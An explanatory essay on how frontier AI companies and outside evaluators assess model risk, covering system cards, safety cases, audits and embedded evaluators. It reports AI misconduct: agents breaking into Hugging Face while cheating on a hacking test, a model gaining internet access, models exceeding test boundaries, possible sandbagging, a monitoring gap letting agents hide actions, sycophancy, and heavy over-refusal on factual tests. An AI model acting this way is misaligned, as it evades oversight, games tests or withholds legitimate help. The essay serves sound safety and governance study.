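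The 2026 cards partly address the complaint. The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests used to assess the High threshold, tests used to assess the Critical threshold, and results that are only informative, so readers can now tell which tests OpenAI relied on. Anthropic gives some thresholds as numbers, including the limit on critical errors in the Opus 4.6 virology trial, and for CB-2 it names the weaknesses it relies on.

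Companies also admit to more dangers than they used to. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, the first time it had released a model with that rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this. A company that admits a danger has to defend its safeguards instead of explaining why high scores are reassuring.

Google's Argon documents seem to have changed least in this respect. Mowshowitz often found scores he had no way to interpret, and he objected that Google switched which older models it compared Argon with so that Argon always won. The model card reports that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which shows only that thresholds existed and that Google considered them met. Google and other companies still mostly don't say what would have changed their minds.

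### How outsiders grade the evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute campaigns on AI risk, which influences what it measures. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. That indicator doesn't count towards the risk-assessment grade, which covers six practices: dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find faults.

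The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and gave them to seven experts, though not every expert graded every subject. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

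Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and one praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. Google DeepMind fared worse because its model cards gave less detail. A reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's work, which included no data on AI research ability.

The reviewers also criticised the leading companies. Almost none had a truly independent review of its evaluations, and none had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected, though Anthropic did run one on Opus 4.6. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. It has since tightened this stage by requiring Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a safety review is now required before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it is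 released to customers.

The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but less reliable for measuring how well they assess risk. The institute can't verify the companies' statements, and it acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on private test methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Simula found the same problem at the other companies, but thought Anthropic disclosed more than they did about comparisons with rival models and about test answers that had leaked into training data.

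Simula's more serious criticism was that Anthropic disclosed bad results in the Mythos 5 card but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. In tests by AISI, the model was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. It was also worse at resisting hidden instructions and at handling self-harm. A factor of seven is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% would matter much less than one from 10% to 70%. Still, someone who read only the summary would have formed a more favorable impression than the evidence supports. OpenAI did better on this point with GPT-6.2, including a decline in jailbreak resistance among its opening highlights.

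Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. An outsider who repeated one of Anthropic's tests could have got a lower score and not known why. Anthropic later changed what appears to be the same safeguard, which now switches to an Opus model instead, according to the revised card.

### What a full report would include

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It starts with chemical and biological benchmarks, and its items fall into six groups.

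| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability the test measures and the route to harm it concerns; what score would rule the danger in or out; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions and how scoring works; how the developer checked the answers; who or what did the grading, and how reliable it was |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model took the test; which safeguards were active; what tools, prompts and attempts it had |
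| Model performance | Typical and best scores; the number of runs; the uncertainty |
| Human baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or why there were none and what the developer used instead |
| Interpretation | What the developer concludes and how the results support it; what results would have changed the conclusion; what it expects from coming models; how long staff had to consider the results before release; whether anyone seriously disagreed |

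Most of this is routine in published science, and companies already do some of it. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's fixed set of jailbreak tests, and xAI's statement about the final version of Grok 4.6 covers part of the elicitation group. AI Lab Watch's complaint falls mainly under the first and last groups. If OpenAI had followed STREAM for o3, it would have had to state the score that would put a model over the threshold, and readers could have compared that with the scores it published.

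STREAM measures how well a company reports a test, so a company could get full marks for its report of a poor test. It also suits benchmarks with fixed questions much better than red-teaming or exercises like Anthropic's, where a few experts' judgements matter more than an average score.

### What companies hold back

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. A realistic question about altering a virus could teach a reader something dangerous, and so could the best report from an expert exercise. Publishing test questions also lets them get into the training data of later models, which ruins the test. Details of how a filter works can help an attacker get past it. Other omissions protect trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not revealing the model's size, hardware or training method.

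These reasons apply much less to the rule behind a decision. If Anthropic had written that a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 would have put Mythos 5.2 over the CB-2 threshold, this would not have helped anyone make a weapon or get past a filter. It would have limited Anthropic's freedom to decide otherwise, which is what an outside reader would want.

A company may not have such a number, because its staff weighed many results together. It could still describe a combination of results that would have led it to the opposite decision, and AI Lab Watch thought this should be easy. If the company can't describe one, a reader has reason to doubt that the tests played much part in the decision.

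## Would a safety case supply the missing argument?

A developer that writes a safety case has to set out the steps that lead from its test results to its verdict. System cards mostly leave these steps out. An outsider can then dispute a particular step in the safety case instead of guessing at the company's reasoning. The steps may still be too weak to justify a release.

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The argument is the claims that together imply the system meets the objective, and the evidence is whatever supports those claims. The scope is the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the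 burden of proof is on the developer.

A safety case's objective has to concern outcomes, so a developer hasn't made one just by following its own safety framework or using the best tests available. It would also have to explain why a model below the framework's thresholds poses an acceptable risk.

The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance traditionally meant following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules didn't push companies to think through everything that could go wrong, and more industries adopted safety cases. A safety case let a company with an unusual design argue directly that it was safe, which is also attractive in AI, where fixed rules quickly go out of date. Most practitioners think that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence that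 they do, and such evidence is hard to get.

### A case for an invented release

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can help with known biological weapons, but the company believes it can't help with new ones. The company borrows an illustrative objective from *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which is that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. The scope is six months of use through the company's own website and programming interface, with every safeguard switched on. The top claim is that the model meets the objective for biological attacks within this scope.

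| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model can't supply the expertise for a new weapon | Exercises in which experts use the model with good tools, and a danger score that the company fixed beforehand |
| A skilled attacker needs at least two weeks to get serious help with a known weapon | Attacks on the complete system, with a record of the testers' skills, hours and access |
| The company detects and blocks such an attacker within two weeks | Staged attacks that the monitoring staff don't know about, with response times |
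| Nobody outside the company can run the model without its safeguards | Attempts by specialists to steal the weights, and records of who has access to them |

To reach the top claim from these four, the company also needs a fifth premise, that no other route to a biological attack adds enough risk to push the total above the bound. Evidence for this premise would come from a search for such routes, preferably by people who didn't write the safety case. Companies that publish only test results usually leave this premise unstated.

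Writing out the argument also shows where the evidence doesn't fit. If the testers attacked the model only through text but customers can let it operate a computer, the tests don't cover the whole scope. That gap could matter a great deal, as Anthropic's desktop pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 showed. The two claims about timing depend on each other. If attackers learn to get help in one week, the argument fails even though the company's monitoring is as good as before.

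Other safety cases would use other premises. For example, a company worried about a model acting on its own would rely more on limiting what the model can reach (containment) and on monitoring the model itself.

### How doubt adds up

The argument needs all five premises. If the company is 95% sure of each, and the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

To be 99% sure of the conclusion, the company would have to be about 99.8% sure of each of the five premises, since 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99. A staff survey or a trial with a few dozen participants seems unlikely to justify that much confidence. Adding premises lowers confidence in the conclusion further, and ten premises at 95% each give only about 60%.

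A false premise doesn't mean that a disaster will follow. It means that the argument no longer gives a reason to believe that the risk is below the bound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk is one in ten million if the argument is sound, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

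That is one in 100,000, a hundred times the objective, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A company that is only 99% sure of its reasoning therefore cannot justify claiming a risk of one in ten million. It would do better to state a looser objective that it can defend.

Premises are rarely independent. A model that deliberately does badly on tests, or a bug in the testing software, could spoil the evidence for several of them at once. The effect on the 77% depends on how the company arrived at its 95% figures.

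People often judge each premise on the assumption that the tests worked. If the company did that, and there is a 10% chance that one fault invalidated all the tests, its confidence in the whole argument falls from 77% to about 70% (0.9 × 0.77). But if each 95% already allows for the shared fault, the premises tend to be false together, which makes it more likely that all five are true. If four of the five percentage points of doubt about each premise come from the same cause, that chance rises from 77% to about 91%, and it can never exceed the 95% confidence in any single premise.

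A shared cause of failure does much more damage when the company is relying on backups, for example when one prompt defeats several layers of safeguards. An argument also has a backup if it needs only one of two claims to be true.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case built around a backup of this kind. The company claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. It argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. The company used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

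As an invented example, suppose the company is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the company can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one of these abilities. But a model that could fail both sets of tests on purpose probably has both abilities, and a 5% chance that this is such a model lowers the company's confidence to about 94%. The argument also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. If the company is only 80% sure of that, its confidence in the whole argument is about 75%, and even perfect tests could not raise it above 80%.

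*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined DeepMind's actual argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that treats an argument as complete only when no credible doubt could still change its conclusion. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. The team then checked the logic of every step, worked out how a model inside Google could cause severe harm, looked for counterexamples, and wrote three opposing arguments. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case are likely to be biased towards showing that the system is safe.

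The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research. They also read the company's safety framework and the model card, but still couldn't tell. The company clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with them. The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a release decision, which would be harsh if it was never meant to support one.

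Some problems concerned the safety case's objective and scope. Google DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", and in other work it had said that this was for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment", but that could mean a few research teams or much of a company with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, which could make it more capable than the version tested.

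The case also did not specify what new behaviour would invalidate it. Barrett and colleagues considered this a fundamental weakness because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make AI products more useful. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to build abilities that the case relies on the model not having.

The test results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini didn't reliably show the two abilities on the company's tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked them in real use. Google DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, and counting the stealth tests overstated how much independent evidence they provided. Two of the reviewers tried to weigh the evidence formally, using probabilities. They found the exercise useful but not the resulting estimates, and the team published no numerical estimates because the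 inputs were too subjective and the evidence overlapped. Calculations like the ones above are therefore better for finding the weakest premise than for measuring the risk.

The weakest premise in this case was probably that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging a company, but the reviewers found only a short analogy supporting this and offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

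Both incidents show that a single change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A model with access to the right system might have to fool its overseers only once, which takes much less skill than deceiving them for months. These examples don't refute the premise outright, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold and both incidents were accidents, whereas the safety case was about deliberate harm.

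The reviewers also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws, and commended Google DeepMind for releasing the tests. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing particular to the company.

### OpenAI's plan for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea before a model is ready for release. OpenAI published it on 28 September 2026, when it had paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited internet access. The company wrote that continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, should require structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case. It called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would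 be hard, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in more detail. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A different member of staff then looks for weaknesses in the case and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

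This would fix part of what critics disliked about Anthropic's ruling on Claude Opus 4.6, because someone is assigned to argue the other side and more than one person can stop the work. But a veto doesn't settle how much risk is too much. Each case's objective would have to specify that, or the decision would again depend on what a few senior people find acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it.

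OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after it published them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security, barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out. Those tests are useful evidence about containment, but they aren't a safety case without an argument that links them to an acceptable level of risk. Three days would also be very little time for a safety case, a dissent report, a response and a review, unless staff had started well before the announcement.

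On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. Outsiders may not get to read them. In the process it describes, the company's oversight bodies and its auditors have access to the cases, while the promise of public disclosure covers investigations of serious incidents.

Outsiders can at least see some of the claims involved. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four that Apollo Research will assess in work that OpenAI describes as complementing its safety cases:

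- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Overseers could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim affects how strongly the evidence supports the previous two. If a model could plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would be much less reassuring. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. A safety case that assumed complete monitoring would have rested on a false premise while that flaw existed. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but neither organisation has verified this.

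### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a March 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of York, argues that AI safety cases follow the form used in other industries but omit much of the practice. In much of the AI work, the safety case is a justification the developer writes once the model exists, rather than a document the developer maintains throughout the system's life.

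The paper compares this with aerospace. Engineers test engines, for example by simulating a bird strike, but they consider an aircraft safe more because of the decisions they made throughout its design than because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer that followed the same practice would record how it dealt with each danger during development, including what it left out of the training data and which designs it rejected because they would be harder to oversee.

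The York researchers also question the usual argument for adopting safety cases, which is that nuclear power and aviation use them. If AI companies leave out the methods those industries rely on, the industries' record is little evidence that AI safety cases will work. Barrett and colleagues similarly criticised Google DeepMind's safety case for assessing the product but not the process or the organisation behind it. The two papers come from the same engineering tradition, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had started from different assumptions.

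OpenAI's plan partly answers the objection, because it requires a safety case before training continues. But OpenAI's guidelines cover a single stage, and the York researchers also criticise proposals to write separate cases for separate stages, since a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

Through-life practice would probably help AI developers less than it helps aerospace engineers. An engineer can often calculate from a part's design how much stress it will bear. An AI developer chooses the training data and rewards but can't predict from them how the model will behave in a new situation. A record of careful decisions is still worth having, but it is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for an aircraft, so the argument has to rely more on tests.

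### Short timelines and decisions already made

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that strong cases are out of reach if very powerful AI arrives soon. Supporters of safety cases acknowledge much of the technical difficulty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* says that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. Barrett and colleagues also doubt that behavioural tests alone could justify such a high-stakes decision.

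Reviewing a safety case need not take long if enough people work on it full time. The review of Google DeepMind's case took about four person-months, spread over three months. A part-time review at that pace would have finished too late for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. Six people working full time could do the same amount of work in about three weeks. That would cover only one round of criticism, however, and a developer that took the criticism seriously might need months to produce better evidence.

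A company may also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a document written to get the system approved. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. The risk of writing a case this way is serious in AI, because the people who write it usually work for a company that wants to release the model. Someone whose task is to show that a model is safe has little reason to look hard for a false premise.

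As a remedy, some researchers propose that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The York researchers object that the UK Ministry of Defence, among others, has considered and rejected this method, and that its inventors meant it to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless found their three opposing arguments useful for exposing weaknesses. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose.

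A dissent report is useful only to the extent that its author is free to write it candidly. Around the time that OpenAI published its guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, but staff who believe the researchers may write milder dissents.

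The best reply to these objections is that even a weak safety case shows which assumption a decision depends on. Barrett and colleagues could attack the premise about stealth because Google DeepMind had written it down. In its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on the premise that a model which can't replace a junior researcher can't dangerously speed up AI research. METR had to identify the gap in that premise itself, while reviewing a survey whose questions were about something else. If Anthropic had stated the premise in a safety case before the release, someone could have challenged it then, and the company might have asked its staff how much the model was speeding up their work.

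## What do outside evaluators and auditors add?

Outside evaluators are useful mainly when they have both independence and access. METR could challenge Anthropic's staff survey because it doesn't work for Anthropic and because the company had shown it summaries of conversations that the public never saw. Independence and access are hard to combine, since the developer usually decides who gets access and on what terms.

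People use "third-party evaluation" for three jobs that support different conclusions. An evaluator who tests a model can find faults in it but learns little about how the developer operates. A reviewer checks whether the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence, and usually has to take the evidence as given. An auditor uses non-public information to compare the developer's claims and practices with a standard, so an audit can show that the evidence was wrong or that the developer broke its own rules.

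### Testing, reviewing and auditing

AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no research sabotage. The favourable result gave Anthropic no reason to change its plans. AISI could easily have missed faults in such a short test of an unfinished model.

METR (2026) had more access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (its unedited written reasoning) and updated answers to a questionnaire about key claims. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, but warned that the figure depended heavily on how it analysed the results. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

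METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey after Anthropic had released the model. METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the ruling did not change. However, the review corrected the published count and showed the difference between replacing a researcher and speeding up research.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to an audit because it assessed companies rather than particular models. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, as well as non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report once the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose. The exercise was still a risk assessment and did not check the companies against an agreed standard. METR designed it to be repeated, and METR's *How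 we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another for August to October.

Outsiders got a closer look at OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even so, the breach and the details that emerged about it put enough pressure on OpenAI that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised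 to let evaluators work inside the company.

### Short tests and expensive questions

AISI's three days were not unusual. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology abilities, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four. It had to test less than it wanted. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

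Outside evaluators need enough access to the model as well as more time. Testers told Axios in July that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how many requests they can send. These limits particularly hurt elicitation and tests of rare behaviour, which need many attempts.

Harder tests also cost more to build. One company asked EquiStamp, which builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would require models to find serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Information about twenty flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the benchmark would go out of date once models could solve it.

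Tests of this kind can also do damage. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of hacking tests. The testers had used special configurations, and some such tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. An outside evaluator that wants to measure a model's full capabilities therefore needs both access and good containment, which small nonprofits may struggle to afford.

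### Depending on the company under test

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but then it may learn nothing, and the company can invite someone less demanding.

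Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and computing credits. It has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small group of philanthropists, companies and governments supplied most of the money. The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, so there may be other ties. Concentrated funding doesn't show that anyone softened a finding, but evaluators who share funders are less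 independent of one another than a system card's long list of names suggests.

### Did companies act on the findings?

An accurate evaluation can still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outside evaluators' findings. It identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

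They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86.0%). They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

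The 86% may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored, because it includes any they fixed quietly or without crediting the evaluator. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. The study also can't show whether outside findings get less attention than internal ones, because outsiders can't see how companies handle internal findings. Deciding whether a response is "proportionate" also takes judgement, and one of the researchers, Stephen Casper, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for more outside scrutiny.

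When a company fixes a reported danger without disclosing it, users are protected, but outsiders can't tell whether the danger still exists. Public documentation doesn't prove the danger is gone either, because a company can announce a fix that nobody outside has verified, as OpenAI did with the flaws in its monitoring.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Rival developers have the staff and computing power that small evaluators lack. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each relaxed some of its external filters for the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

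*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude model played the user in thousands of simulated conversations with four OpenAI models, and another graded the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was grading. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. The general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did worse on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they helped with requests about improvised bombs, spyware and buying nuclear materials on the dark web, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and some came to endorse a simulated user's apparent delusions after a few turns.

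OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Opus 4 did worse on scheming tests when it was allowed to reason first.

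It is hard to tell how much of this was new to either company. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. It seemed to gain more from Anthropic's unusual scenarios, which it said went beyond the areas it prioritised internally. One such scenario tested whether a model would report wrongdoing to the press without being asked. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models. The jailbreaks and refusals are plausible examples, but Anthropic may already have known about both.

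The exercise couldn't affect any release decision because every model was already public. Neither company had an insider's view of the other's models. Anthropic couldn't use tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. It also warned that its absolute scores were not meaningful because the starting scenarios were fairly arbitrary.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results came out and said the model was much better on sycophancy and misuse. It credited its own training methods and work already under way. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's findings improved the model, a problem that also limits the Belfer Center study.

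### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Readers tend to treat every outside check as an audit, even when the evaluator had only a few days with a model.

| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude | Practice in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information the company supplies | Something about the properties of a particular system | The best that existed; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
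| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, covering the full range of relevant systems and processes | More confidence about the whole company, but not enough to rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence that no important conclusion depends on the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

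Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff shows why the level matters. An auditor who relied on the company's summary would have read that nobody thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher. An auditor with the original answers and the right to interview staff could have found the miscount and questioned the eleven people Anthropic didn't follow up with. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to rule out deception by establishing that Anthropic hadn't altered or omitted any answers. There is no sign that it did either.

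METR's company-level assessments seem to have some features of AAL-2, because they cover internal models and how companies use and monitor them. But METR relied on the participants for much of this information. The two highest levels need more research, for example on how auditors could analyse secrets without seeing them directly. Audits also go out of date quickly when models change, so *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a conclusion lapse automatically once its key assumptions no longer hold.

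Some of the people behind this proposal promote auditing. The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and others work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Their interest is a reason for some caution about how much audits would achieve, but their low rating of present practice is more believable because they were partly rating their own work. Not every listed author necessarily endorses every claim.

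### The promise to let evaluators inside

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model through training and talk to the people who made decisions about it. This could address evaluators' lack of time before a release, as well as harm that happens before release, as it did at Hugging Face.

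Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Accenture and Anthropic also have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's products. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter against embedding anyone who does other substantial business with the company being assessed. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

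Publication rights were harder to agree on than access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. Accenture could count as a new firm, although the reporting terms for its work were still unsettled.

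Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI set out its own principles on 22 September, including time for a company to address findings before publication. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether overseers could tell | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish some of what staff say |
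| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Some of these terms are better than usual. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control apart from the redactions, and will report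 which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

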